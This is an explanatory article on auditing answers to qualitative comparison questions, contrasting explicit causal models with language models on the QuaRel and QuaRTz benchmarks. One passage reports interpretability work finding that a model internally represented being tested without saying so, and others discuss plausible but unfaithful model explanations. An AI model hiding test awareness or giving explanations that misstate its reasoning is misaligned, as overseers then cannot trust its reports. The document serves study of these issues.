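# Explicit Causal Models and Language Models on Qualitative Reasoning Questions: Can the Answer Be Audited?

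## Qualitative comparison questions and what it means to audit an answer

A qualitative comparison question asks whether some quantity is higher or lower in one situation than in another, and it can be answered without numbers. Elementary science exams contain many such questions. *QUAREL* (Tafjord, Clark and colleagues, 2018) gives this one as its first example: Alan's toy car rolls further on a wood floor than on thick carpet. Does that suggest (A) that the carpet has more resistance, or (B) that the floor does? The answer is (A).

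A program can get to (A) by using a qualitative causal model, a short list of signed links between quantities. A quantity here is anything there can be more or less of, such as friction, speed, distance or heat. A positive link (q+) means that one quantity rises as the other rises, and a negative link (q-) means that one falls as the other rises. The program turns Alan's story into a formal statement, looks up the negative link between friction and distance, and concludes from the longer roll on wood that the carpet has more friction.

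A language model, by contrast, is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that training adjusts until the network predicts text well. Given Alan's story and the two options, it computes which continuation is most likely and outputs "A". Many language models also write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before or alongside the answer. For Alan's car, the model might write that things roll further where there is less friction, and the car rolled further on wood, so the carpet has more friction. These steps are almost word for word what the causal model would give, but they may not have produced the "A".

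A signed link contains much less information than an equation. *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (Lian and Forbus, 2025) calls these links qualitative proportionalities and describes them as partial information about how one quantity depends on another. Suppose the distance a car rolls is some function of friction, the strength of the push, and other things. Then q-(friction, distance) means only that the function decreases as friction increases while everything else stays fixed. It does not specify the steepness or shape of the decrease. If Alan pushed the car harder on the wood, everything else would not be fixed, and the longer roll would no longer show which surface has more friction.

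### QuaRel and QuaRTz

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from two datasets that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built. QuaRel, the earlier one, has 2,771 story questions with two options each, over a fixed list of 19 quantities. About half of them (1,395) concern friction and connect five quantities: friction, heat, distance, speed and smoothness. The rest cover 14 more, with relations such as exercise intensity and sweat. Each question comes with a logical form, the formal statement on which a reasoner can work. For Alan's car it is:

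```
qrel(distance, higher, world1) →
    qrel(friction, higher, world2) ; qrel(friction, higher, world1)
```

A "world" is one of the two situations, the car on wood (world1) or the car on carpet (world2). The part before the arrow is the fact given in the story, that distance is higher in world1 than in world2. The two answer options come after the arrow, and the reasoner must find which of them follows. A semantic parser is a program that translates the English into such a line. Here it has to map "rolls further" to distance and "resistance" to friction without mixing up the floors. This can be difficult because QuaRel's question writers described differences in smoothness with phrases as varied as "not as rough", "stickier" and "barely a touch", and because changing "more" to "less" is enough to reverse the correct answer.

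The crowdworkers who wrote the questions never saw the notation. Each received a relation in plain English (for example, more friction makes an object travel slower), chose two objects, people or situations to compare, and wrote a story. Three workers then independently answered follow-up questions about each item: which option is correct, which quantity the options ask about, whether that quantity is higher or lower in the correct option, whether the options ask about one situation or two, and what comparison the story makes. QuaRel's logical forms have so few slots that these answers fill them all. A person who answered the 278 questions in the development set scored 96.4%, and Tafjord and colleagues attribute the misses to annotation errors and ambiguous wording.

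QuaRTz replaces the fixed list with general statements in ordinary English, such as "More pollutants mean poorer air quality." Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *QUARTZ*, picked 400 of these statements from a large body of text by searching for words like "increase" and "faster". Crowdworkers marked the two properties in each statement and wrote questions that apply it to a particular case, such as what happens to the air in Mona's city when the city starts producing more pollutants. Each of the 3,864 questions comes with its general statement, which a system has to read before it can use the link between the quantities.

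Half of the QuaRTz questions (1,932) are flipped versions of the other half, with wording such as "more" changed to "less" so that the correct option changes. The flipped questions were added because the question writers reversed the direction of the statement they were shown only about 10% of the time, so a system could have done well by matching words. In a sample of 100 questions, about 68% used a different comparative expression from the general statement, and about 35% required everyday knowledge to connect the two, such as knowing that a broken air conditioner means higher temperatures. Three people who answered 100 questions with access to the statements averaged 95.0%.

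Both datasets annotate the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. In Mona's case, workers marked "greater" and "amount of pollutants" as the change, and "decreases" and "air quality" as the effect. A grader can therefore check whether a system identified the right quantities and directions, which a two-option score does not show. However, a correct answer from a current language model may be partly recall. QuaRTz has been on the open web since 2019, and Lian and Forbus think it very likely that the training text of current models includes all of it.

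### Four checks

Auditing an answer means checking how the system produced it, as well as whether it matches the answer key. The system leaves some record, which may be a logical form and a list of links, a paragraph of written reasoning, or the numbers inside a network. An inspector can ask four questions about this record.

1. Does the record show what produced the answer?
2. Can an error be traced to one step?
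3. Can the answer to a changed question be predicted from the record?
4. Can a fault be repaired without disturbing the rest?

Suppose a system wrongly answers (B) for Alan's car. If it reasons from an explicit model, the error can be in only a few places. The parser may have swapped the two worlds or picked the wrong quantity, or the link between friction and distance may have the wrong sign. The same mistake is much harder to trace inside a neural network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for a stable causal unit that an inspector can point to, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for whether the intervention worked. Many current accounts of network internals do not meet this standard, partly because several features can seem to drive the same behavior and researchers have no principled way to tell which is the actual cause.

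Prediction is the check that researchers have turned into a number. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call the idea counterfactual simulatability. Someone reads a question, the system's answer and its explanation, and then guesses how the system will answer a different question. A good explanation allows guesses about many new questions, and the guesses turn out right. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much the explanation adds to guesses that an observer could have made without it:

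$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an observer guesses right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 20%. An NSG of 100% means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, and a negative NSG means the explanation misleads the observer.

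The test has to be limited to questions the explanation covers. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from the earlier paper in which a language model compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. This explanation doesn't let a reader predict the model's answer about a pea and a dollar bill, because that depends on the weight the model assigns to the bill. Explicit causal models have the same limit. An inspector can use q-(friction, distance) to predict that the answer will reverse if Alan's car rolls further on the carpet, but not whether the parser will handle "shag" in place of "carpet".

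One edit corrects a wrong sign in a causal model, and only the answers that relied on that link can change. A language model has no separate entry for the link between friction and distance, so someone has to retrain it or alter its weights directly, and all its other answers depend on the same weights. One reason Lian and Forbus give for keeping a symbolic system is that its knowledge can grow a piece at a time, while language models learn in large batches.

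### Faithful, plausible and correct

The check on what produced the answer rests on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the system's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, developers can train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to any system, and it will produce convincing paragraphs that may have nothing to do with how the system decided. The paper describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the system's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the judge could receive in that situation.

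Correctness is separate from both. A causal model with the sign of the friction link reversed would give the wrong answer, (B), for Alan's car, and its record would faithfully show how it got there. If the parser also swapped the worlds, the two errors would cancel and the program would give the correct answer, (A). This is a real risk when there are only two options, and a score based on final letters cannot detect it.

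A language model can give a correct explanation alongside a wrong answer. AlGhamdi, Nuamah and Bundy (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Qualitative Reasoning Tasks*, put QuaRTz questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for an explanation with each answer. One question was whether a submarine that must withstand water pressure would have an easier test at 500 feet or at 1,500 feet. The explanation correctly stated that pressure grows with depth and that 1,500 feet is the more rigorous test, which supports 500 feet, but the answer given was 1,500 feet. The text alone doesn't show whether the principle played no part in the choice, or whether it did and something went wrong at the word "easier".

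This uncertainty is normal with a language model, because nobody can directly observe how it produces an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. An explanation could score well on NSG, one such proxy, by accurately describing the model's usual behavior without describing the computation behind any particular answer.

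### The dispute

Differential qualitative analysis, the standard symbolic method for these questions, takes a known difference between two aligned situations and passes it along signed links to find out what else differs. Lian and Forbus argue for explicit models on the grounds that an answer from this method always rests on an explicit qualitative causal model. A language model might solve the same problem, but its answer would not rest on such a model. Read narrowly, this claim is true by construction, but how much it matters is disputed.

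One objection is about coverage, the share of questions that a system can process at all, since even an excellent record is no help with a question the system cannot read. When Tafjord and colleagues tried a hand-written parser on QuaRel's friction questions, it failed to parse 66% of them, which they called the typical brittleness of hand-built systems. The QuaRTz paper counts it as an advance that nobody has to specify the relations formally beforehand. Lian and Forbus concede the point about coverage. In their experiment, the language model alone identified far more of the relevant quantities than the symbolic system did with or without help, and they want a hybrid that keeps the record.

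The other objection is that inspectors can examine language models in other ways. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and found that the models' explanations of their own answers gave between 11% and 37% of the possible gain in prediction. Explanations from other models, even stronger ones, helped less, which they took as a sign that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. But for the ten models whose rates they list, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving it into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

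Inspectors can also skip the written explanation and examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one network to turn activations into a readable description and a second to rebuild the activations from that description. At the AI company Anthropic, this method helped reveal cases in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company wants such tools because reading models' outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps.

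However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can be highly plausible and still unfaithful, and that only a check that could refute it counts as evidence. The paper calls for deriving predictions from the description, intervening on the model, and seeing whether its behavior changes as predicted.

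The case for explicit models also has a gap at the step where a parser translates English into a logical form, because the stronger parsers in the QuaRel paper are themselves neural networks. If one of them swaps the wood floor and the carpet, an inspector can see the swap in the logical form but can't see why the parser made it.

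## How a qualitative causal model derives an answer, and what its record shows

Once a parser has produced the logical form for Alan's car, a person could derive the answer with pencil and paper. Forbus developed the method in *Qualitative Process Theory* (1984), partly for a program that taught Navy trainees about steam propulsion plants. Its steps follow from definitions, so an inspector can learn most of what matters about the record by working through examples, without running an experiment.

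### Quantities, processes and links

In this theory, a quantity such as the level of water in a cup has an amount and a rate of change, but neither has to be given as a number. The theory describes the amount only as above or below a few values that affect what happens next. For a pan of water on a stove, one of these values is the boiling point. Warming the water from 70 to 80 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't change the description, which is that heat is flowing in, but reaching 212 degrees does, because the water starts to boil.

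Processes make quantities change. Forbus's description of heat flow needs two objects and a path between them. The path must be able to conduct heat, and the first object must be hotter than the second. While those conditions hold, the first object loses heat and the second gains it, at a rate that rises with the difference in temperature. Forbus's theory assumes that every change in a physical system traces back to some process. If the list of processes is complete, a reasoner can therefore rule out causes as well as propose them.

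Processes change some quantities directly, and signed links pass those changes on to other quantities. Water flowing into a cup increases the amount of water, and the level rises because it has a positive link to the amount. As with friction and distance, the link gives only the direction of the change. Forbus lists level = amount, level = amount², and level = amount × temperature among the equations that would fit it.

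The order of the quantities in these links varies, so anyone reading the records needs to know which order they use. Forbus puts the dependent quantity first, while QuaRel puts it second. In QuaRel's notation, q-(friction, speed) means that speed falls as friction rises. Crouse and Forbus write the same link as q-(speed, friction) in *Towards High-Precision Understanding of Comparative Analysis Problems Expressed in Natural Language*.

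### Comparing two situations

The cup example follows one situation through time, while a qualitative comparison question sets two situations side by side. For this, differential qualitative analysis gives each quantity a value of +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it is higher, equal or lower in the second situation than in the first. If $s$ is the sign of the link between friction and distance, then with everything else equal:

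$$DQ(\text{distance}) = s \cdot DQ(\text{friction})$$

Here $s = -1$, so more friction gives less distance. The signs multiply along a chain of links. Smoothness reduces friction and friction reduces distance, so the sign from smoothness to distance is (−1) × (−1) = +1, and a smoother floor gives a longer roll.

Before a reasoner can pass any sign, it has to know what in one situation corresponds to what in the other. In Alan's story, the car matches itself and the wood matches the carpet. QuaRel's world1 and world2 tags supply these matches, but a more general system has to find them. Klenk, Forbus and colleagues (2005), in *Solving Everyday Physical Reasoning Problems by Analogy using Sketches*, found them by analogy, using a program that looks for matching structure in two descriptions. They chose 13 of the 68 problems in the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test, which employers use to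 assess applicants for technical jobs.

One problem shows two acrobats on ropes and asks which will find it easier to keep her balance. The program searched a store of sketched examples and retrieved one of a person balancing with a pole. Someone had labeled this example with a positive link between the pole's length and the person's stability. The program copied the link to both acrobats, matched one acrobat with the other, measured their poles in the sketch, and correctly chose the acrobat with the longer pole. An inspector could question any of these steps, including whether the retrieved example was suitable.

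Matching also works within a single object. In another problem, a railcar has its load towards the back, and the program must determine which of its wheels pushes down harder on the track. The program maps the railcar onto itself, matching the rear wheel to the front wheel, and then compares the two.

Klenk and colleagues' program treated a quantity as unchanged unless something in its model constrained that quantity or it was known to differ. Some default like this is unavoidable, since no story lists everything that stayed the same. But the answer depends on this assumption, so a record that leaves it out is incomplete.

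### The toy car, line by line

The full derivation for Alan's car, in QuaRel's notation, has five lines:

```
1. qrel(distance, higher, world1)           the story
2. q-(friction, distance)                   the causal model
3. opposite(world1, world2)                 a general fact
4. qrel(P, D, W) and q-(P, P')
     and opposite(W, W')
     → qrel(P', D, W')                      a general rule
5. qrel(friction, higher, world2)           from lines 1 to 4
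```

Line 4 is the rule that if a quantity is higher in one world, a quantity negatively linked to it is higher in the other. Line 5 follows from substituting distance for P, friction for P', "higher" for D, world1 for W and world2 for W'. World2 is the carpet, so line 5 matches option (A), which says the carpet has more resistance. Nothing in the five lines leads to option (B).

Tafjord and colleagues print both the rule and the link in a footnote, but the two don't quite match. With distance as P and friction as P', the rule requires q-(distance, friction), but the model contains q-(friction, distance), so the reasoner has to read the link backwards, from effect to cause.

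The backward reading is valid here if the push and everything else were the same on both floors. If the floors had equal friction, the car would have rolled equally far on both. If the wood had more friction, the car would have rolled less far on it. It rolled further on wood, so the wood must have less friction. A complete record would have an extra line for this step that states the assumption of equal pushes.

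### Editing the record

An inspector can test the record by changing one thing at a time and applying the same rules again.

| Edit | What follows about friction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Higher in world2 | (A) |
| Change the link from q- to q+ | Higher in world1 | (B) |
| Delete the link | Nothing | None |
| Swap the worlds in line 1 only | Higher in world1 | (B) |
| Swap the worlds in line 1 and in both options | Higher in world1 | (A) |

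The answer in the last row stays the same because the tags are arbitrary. If world1 refers to the carpet everywhere, option (A) now means "friction higher in world1". A swap would change the answer only if it were inconsistent.

The table is relevant to all four audit checks. Deleting the link removes the answer, so the link was needed to produce it. This test could miss the link's role if the model also had a second route, such as q-(friction, speed) and q+(speed, distance). The answer would then remain after the deletion, and the inspector would have to break both routes to remove it.

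A wrong sign and a swapped world both give (B), so an inspector can't tell from the letter alone which fault occurred. The inspector can tell from the lines of the record, since a wrong sign appears in line 2 and a swapped world in line 1. Anyone who knows the rules can also predict the right-hand column before the program runs.

Correcting the sign of the link between friction and distance also changes answers about smoothness and distance, because the model derives them through friction, but not answers about friction and heat. Anyone planning the correction can list the affected questions in advance by searching the stored derivations for that link.

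In the case described in the deletion row, a system taking a two-option test may have to pick an answer even though none follows, and it will be right about half the time. The record should mark that answer as a guess, or a reader will take it for a conclusion.

### Longer derivations and shorter explanations

The toy car is about as simple as such problems get. *Comparative Analysis* (Weld, 1987) presents a program for harder ones, in which quantities change over time. In its main example, a block on a spring slides back and forth on a frictionless table, and the program has to work out whether each cycle takes longer if the block is heavier.

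The program answers that the block takes longer to reach its rest position and generates an explanation, to which Weld added the name of the rule behind each step. The position and the spring are unchanged, so the force is unchanged. The mass is greater, so the same force produces less acceleration. The block therefore moves more slowly and takes longer to arrive. To extend the result to the whole cycle, Weld had to add equations for the conservation of energy, because without them the program couldn't derive that both blocks swing equally far.

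The first step is true only if the forces on the two blocks are compared at the same position instead of at the same time. At any given moment the heavy block and the light block are in different places, so the spring pulls on them with different forces. Weld calls position the "perspective" of the comparison, and the argument is not sound without it. The program keeps track of perspectives while it reasons but removes them from the printed explanation. So even with an explicit reasoner, the text that people read can be an abridged version of the record, and an inspector needs the full version to check the argument.

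Weld proved that his rules are sound, meaning they never give a wrong answer if the model is right. But they don't always give an answer. If someone pulls the block further back before letting go, the block moves faster but also has further to travel. The two effects cancel, so the cycle takes the same time as before. The program can't derive this, and Weld thought the explanation was probably beyond qualitative physics.

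Weld also considered running the rules in reverse, to get from a symptom to a list of possible faults. One rule says that a lower speed over the same distance means a longer time. The converse fails because a trip that took longer need not have been slower throughout; the block could have been faster at first and slower later. The backward step for Alan's car works because it compares single values, one of which must be higher than, lower than or equal to the other. Speeds that vary over a whole trip need not be related in any of these ways. He suggested that the reversed rules might still help generate candidate faults, which someone would then have to test.

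Exaggeration is a different way to answer the same kind of question. In Weld's *Exaggeration* (1988), the program pushes the change to an extreme, simulates the result, and scales the conclusion back down. Suppose hot oil flows through a pipe surrounded by cold water. If the oil flows faster, does it leave the pipe hotter or colder? Infinitely fast oil would spend almost no time in the pipe and lose almost no heat, so faster oil comes out hotter. Crouse and Forbus give a similar example with a toy car. On a carpet with infinite resistance, the car's speed would be zero, so more resistance means less speed.

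These explanations are short and easy to follow, but the method assumes that the effect keeps going in one direction. Infinite water would kill a houseplant, so exaggeration would conclude that even a dry plant is better off without more water. *Theories of Comparative Analysis* (Weld, 1988) presents the two methods as complements. Differential analysis never gives a wrong answer to a comparative question, while exaggeration solves more problems, often with simpler explanations, but is sometimes misleading. An inspector who judged the two methods by how readable their explanations are would often prefer the less reliable one.

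### When two influences disagree

Suppose Alan now builds two ramps of the same length. The first leads onto the wood floor, and the second is steeper and leads onto the carpet. On which floor does the car roll further? The model needs a second link, q+(slope, distance), and both slope and friction are higher in world2. The slope link implies that the car rolls further in world2, but the friction link implies that it rolls further in world1.

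Simple arithmetic shows that the conflict is real. If the car loses no energy on the ramp, it rolls a distance $d = h/\mu$ along the floor, where $h$ is its starting height and $\mu$ measures the floor's resistance. If the car starts at a height of 10 cm on the first ramp and the wood has $\mu = 0.05$, it rolls 2 m. On the second ramp, it starts at 20 cm.

| Resistance of the carpet ($\mu$) | Distance on the carpet | Compared with 2 m on wood |
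|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2.5 m | Further |
| 0.10 | 2 m | The same |
| 0.16 | 1.25 m | Less far |

Slope and friction both increase in all three rows, so a method that uses only signs cannot distinguish the rows and should report that the answer is undetermined. Forbus gives the general case, in which a quantity depends positively on one factor and negatively on another. If both factors rise, their signs don't determine how the quantity changes, but if the first rises and the second stays constant, the quantity rises. A good record would also name the two conflicting links, so that a person knows what to measure to settle the question.

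Qualitative reasoners don't always show why they gave no answer. Weld asked his program about a heavier block on a stiffer spring, where the added weight lengthens the cycle and the added stiffness shortens it. The program found no answer and, in his words, "simply acts mute". It also gives no answer when the block is pulled further back, although that question has a definite answer. Weld left making the program recognize when no answer exists to future work. Until it can, a reader can't tell whether a question has no definite answer or the rules are too weak to find it.

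QuaRel's setup has a worse problem, because its logical forms can hold only one compared quantity from the story, either as a comparison or as a pair of high and low values. A parser given the two-ramp question would have to drop either the slope or the friction, and the reasoner would then derive a definite answer from whichever was left. Even if the logical form kept both facts, the rule in line 4 doesn't require other things to be equal, so the reasoner could derive both that the car rolls further in the first world and that it rolls further in the second. If the program stopped at the first result, its answer would depend on the order in which someone had typed the links.

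### Clear records of wrong answers

The record starts at the logical form, so it does not show parsing errors such as the dropped slope. If the parser misreads the question, the reasoner will validly derive an answer to a different question. Sometimes the final answer to the original question will still be right. Suppose the parser takes "rolls further" to be about speed and writes qrel(speed, higher, world1). The link q-(friction, speed) then gives more friction on the carpet, which is answer (A). Neither the score nor the derivation reveals the misreading, so someone has to compare line 1 with the English question to find it.

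This matters more because parsing is the hard part. Tafjord and colleagues found that the causal theories were small and easy to write, but that mapping the varied language of questions onto them was difficult. Crouse and Forbus agree, and they try to start the record earlier. When their symbolic language system reads that a child is "weaker" than an adult, it lists the possible meanings, including less strong and less effective, and records that only one can hold. An inspector can then see which meaning the system chose and which it rejected. The trade-off is narrower coverage, as the system could not yet handle the full range of language in QuaRel.

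The links themselves can also be false. "More friction, less speed" holds for a coasting car but not for a battery-powered car starting from rest on ice, where the wheels spin and more friction would help it get going. The QuaRel model would still derive that this car goes faster on ice than on carpet, and the derivation would be as tidy as the one for Alan's car. Crouse and Forbus point out that QuaRel's links don't specify the types of things they apply to, and that everyday explanations often leave this out too.

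Forbus had anticipated this in 1984 with a small formula:

$$Q_0 = (a - b\,Q_2) \times Q_1$$

If $b$ is positive, the bracket is positive when $Q_2$ is below $a/b$, so $Q_0$ rises with $Q_1$, but above $a/b$ the bracket is negative and $Q_0$ falls as $Q_1$ rises. At $a/b$, $Q_0$ does not depend on $Q_1$. Because no single sign is correct for the link between $Q_0$ and $Q_1$, the theory normally places links inside a process or a description of a state, with conditions for when they hold. The friction link could be restricted to cases where nothing is driving the object by pushing against the surface. The derivation would then include the statement that Alan's car is coasting, which an inspector could check against the story.

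A model's conditions cover only the exceptions that someone thought of. In Weld's model of a spring, the force grows in proportion to the stretch, however far the spring stretches. His program can work out that a faster block will stretch the spring further, but it can't predict that the spring might break, because the model doesn't include breaking.

Adding conditions, word meanings and background facts makes the model more accurate and the record longer. Klenk and colleagues' program drew on a knowledge base of 1.2 million facts and more than 38,000 concepts. A single derivation uses only a tiny part of this, so it may still be readable. It is much harder to check that nothing elsewhere in the knowledge base should have changed the answer, such as a forgotten second influence on distance. For this purpose, Forbus defined a statement that lists all the quantities that affect a given one.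 If the record includes this statement, an inspector has a definite list to check, though someone still has to vouch that the list is complete.

### What "causal" adds

The reasoner for Alan's car inferred the cause from the effect. Any reasoner that passes signs along links can do this. If $DQ(\text{distance}) = s \cdot DQ(\text{friction})$, then multiplying both sides by $s$ gives $DQ(\text{friction}) = s \cdot DQ(\text{distance})$, because $s^2 = 1$. Replacing q-(friction, distance) with q-(distance, friction) therefore still gives (A), although the new link, read causally, would mean that rolling further makes a floor less rough.

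Causal direction matters when someone acts on the system. Suppose Alan pushes his car harder on the carpet and it rolls further. Passing the sign backwards from distance to friction would wrongly imply that the carpet's friction has fallen. A reasoner that respects causal direction avoids this mistake because the change started with the push, and distance doesn't affect friction.

Forbus (1993) recalls in *Qualitative process theory* that he ran into a similar error while working on the steam-plant program. He first used an existing method that passed changes through a network of equations. From the equation relating heat, temperature and mass, the method could produce the sensible argument that increased heat causes the temperature to rise, but also the argument that increased heat causes the amount of stuff to drop. The equation permits both because it has no direction. In Forbus's own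 theory, flows can change heat and mass directly, while temperature depends on both, so only the first argument counts as causal.

An explicit model can therefore contain causal knowledge that an equation or a correlation lacks, and an inspector can see it in the direction of the links and the processes behind them. But answering Alan's question requires only working out what the longer roll suggests about the two floors. A list of correlations with the right signs would give the same answer by the same steps, so a correct answer to this kind of question is not evidence that a system has used causal direction.

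## Benchmark results: right answers and right intermediate steps

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups used the annotations in QuaRel and QuaRTz to score systems on intermediate steps as well as answers. Language models have since overtaken these systems on final answers, but the older results measure how often a right answer comes with a wrong step, which an answer score leaves out.

### Exact logical forms

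QuaSP, the parser in the QuaRel paper, has two neural networks. One reads the question and its options, and the other builds the logical form through a series of choices, such as which quantity the story compares, in which direction, and in which world. A grammar restricts each choice, so the form always has a valid structure, though its content may be wrong.

Tafjord and colleagues describe an inference program that takes QuaSP's finished form and works out which option follows from the story, although Crouse and Forbus describe QuaSP as completely neural, with no qualitative reasoner. The inference program matters for an audit because, with it, the form determines the answer whenever exactly one option follows.

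Worlds, the two situations a question compares, accounted for about 70% of QuaSP's errors on the development set, and quantities accounted for about 25%. A parser can learn that "faster" refers to speed, but the two situations are new in almost every question, and one question may call the same situation "shag carpeting" and then "carpet", or "beach" and then "sand".

An improved version, QuaSP+, therefore identifies the worlds before parsing. A tagger marks every phrase that describes a situation, and a short procedure sorts the phrases into two groups, mainly by shared spelling. The program then replaces the phrases with labels, so the parser receives a sentence saying that Alan's car "rolls further on WORLD1 than on WORLD2". An inspector can check this relabeled text to see whether the program mixed up the floors. Shared spelling connects "wet tennis court" with "wet court", but it helps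 little with "beach" and "sand".

The extra step raised the share of right answers on the test set from 56.1% to 68.7%. The share of exact logical forms, in which every slot matches the annotation, rose from 32.2% to 43.8%. If an exact form always gives the right answer, the share of QuaSP+'s right answers that came from an inexact form is

$$\frac{68.7 - 43.8}{68.7} \approx 36\%$$

The same arithmetic applies to the paper's other results. QuaSP+Zero, in the last row, is a variant for quantities that never appeared in training. The researchers removed all questions about a quantity, such as speed, from the training data, gave the parser a few words for it ("speed", "velocity", "fast"), and tested it on the removed questions.

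| Parser and test questions | Right answers | Exact forms | Right answers that came from inexact forms | Accuracy when the form is inexact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaSP, all | 56.1% | 32.2% | 43% | 35% |
| QuaSP+, all | 68.7% | 43.8% | 36% | 44% |
| QuaSP+, friction only | 74.5% | 59.0% | 21% | 38% |
| QuaSP+Zero, unseen quantities | 59.5% | 25.7% | 57% | 45% |

QuaSP+Zero did somewhat better than chance on questions about new quantities, but more than half of its right answers came with a form that didn't match the annotation.

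The 36% is a minimum, given how the paper counts exact forms. If some exact forms led to wrong answers, for instance through labeling mistakes, more of the right answers must have come from inexact forms. However, an inexact form isn't always a bad record. Tafjord and colleagues point out that a form whose only error is in a world reverses the answer, which helps explain why accuracy in the last column is below 50%. But if every world error had reversed the answer, accuracy would have been even lower.

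On the development set, QuaSP gave 62.1% right answers and 37.4% exact forms, so about 39% of its inexact forms led to the right answer. Only about 30% of its errors involved something other than worlds. Even if none of those changed the answer, some forms with world errors must also have led to right answers. One possible cause is the harmless swap described earlier, in which the parser exchanges world1 and world2 throughout the form. An inspector would accept such a form even though it fails an exact-match test. The 36% therefore includes both sound and unsound records, and separating them would require a grader that accepts equivalent forms.

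### Systems built by hand

Tafjord and colleagues also wrote a parser by hand for the friction questions. It had 142 rules, and they spent several days on it before collecting any questions. As the first section mentioned, it failed to parse 66% of them. The researchers counted each failure as half a point, as for a random guess, and the parser scored 57.7% overall. Its accuracy $x$ on the questions it could parse follows from

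$$0.66 \times 0.5 + 0.34\,x = 0.577$$

which gives $x \approx 73\%$. If friction questions make up half of the test set, as they do of the whole dataset, this rests on fewer than 100 questions, so it is only a rough figure.

Even so, 73% is disappointing. QuaSP+ scored 74.5% on all the friction questions, including the ones the hand-written rules could not parse, which were probably harder. The hand-written parser is easier to inspect in one respect, because it produces nothing when it fails. A user who refused the guesses would have received right answers to about 25% of the questions, wrong answers to about 9%, and no answer to the rest. QuaSP+ always produces a form, so an inspector can't spot its failures by looking for missing forms.

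Crouse and Forbus had a more general language system learn rules for identifying the quantities in a question. The system looks for statements that separate questions about one quantity from questions about others. For "The small child was much weaker than the adult", one candidate statement is that a child is involved. This is useless because it fits 5 questions about strength and 22 about other quantities. Another candidate, a comparison with the meaning of "weaker", fits 17 questions about strength and only 3 others, so the system puts it in the rule. The system also stores the counts, so an inspector can read both the rule and the evidence for it.

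The rules identified the right quantity in 64.4% of development questions and 59.8% of test questions, compared with about 5% for guessing. In 65 of the 99 errors on the development set, the system confused two quantities that directly influence each other. This was clearest in questions about strength, where the system labeled only eight correctly and labeled seven as distance.

Whether a confusion like this changes the answer depends on whether the two quantities change in the same direction. Friction lowers both distance and speed, so mistaking distance for speed can leave the answer correct, as in the earlier example with Alan's car. But friction raises heat, so mistaking heat for speed would reverse the answer. The system also made this kind of mistake, labeling four questions about temperature as questions about speed.

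A preliminary version of the full system scored 34.2% on the development set. This is low, but it isn't comparable with the 50% expected from guessing, because it measures how often the system generated the right answer, an approach meant to avoid relying on a choice between two options. Crouse and Forbus expected explicit representations to be sturdier than neural systems in the long run. This result can't support that claim, because the system still misread the quantity in about 40% of test questions.

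### Language models that give only an answer

Other researchers got better scores by dropping the logical form. In the QuaRTz paper, Tafjord and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They first tried a version trained on a large set of general science questions. It scored 76.0% on the original QuaRTz questions and 33.2% on the flipped ones, in which the correct answer changes. The average is 54.6%, close to chance. A model would score roughly this way if it matched "more" in the question with "more" in what it had learned, regardless of what the question asked.

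Training on QuaRTz itself, with equal numbers of original and flipped questions, mostly closed the gap. The best version, also trained on exam questions about reading passages, scored 77.3% on the original questions and 70.2% on the flipped ones, for 73.7% overall.

That version searched for a relevant general statement, such as "More pollutants mean poorer air quality", and read it along with each question. When the researchers supplied the correct statement, the score rose to 79.8%. When they removed the statements from both training and testing, it fell only to 68.8%. The model therefore beat chance by about 19 points without any statement, compared with 30 points with the correct one. The researchers concluded that BERT already had some qualitative knowledge. So a correct answer that appears next to the correct statement doesn't show that the model used the statement.

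Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, tried to make such models behave more as if they followed a rule. They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and measured how often it contradicted itself on reversed questions. One QuaRel question asks whether the sun would appear larger on Mercury or Earth. If "larger" becomes "smaller", the answer must change from Mercury to Earth. RoBERTa scored 80.0% on QuaRel's test questions but broke this kind of rule in 19.2% of cases.

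Their method has two parts. Experts wrote opposites for common words, and a program used them to generate 836 reversed questions for training. A second term in the training objective then penalizes the model for treating a question and its reversal differently:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = \left|\,\log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a_{\text{rev}} \mid q_{\text{rev}})\,\right|$$

Here $a$ is the correct answer to the question $q$, and $a_{\text{rev}}$ is the correct answer to the reversed question. If the model gives Mercury a probability of 0.9 for $q$ and Earth a probability of 0.3 for the reversed question, the penalty is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If both probabilities are 0.9, the penalty is zero. It is also zero if both are 0.1, when the model is consistently wrong, so the method still needs the usual penalty for wrong answers.

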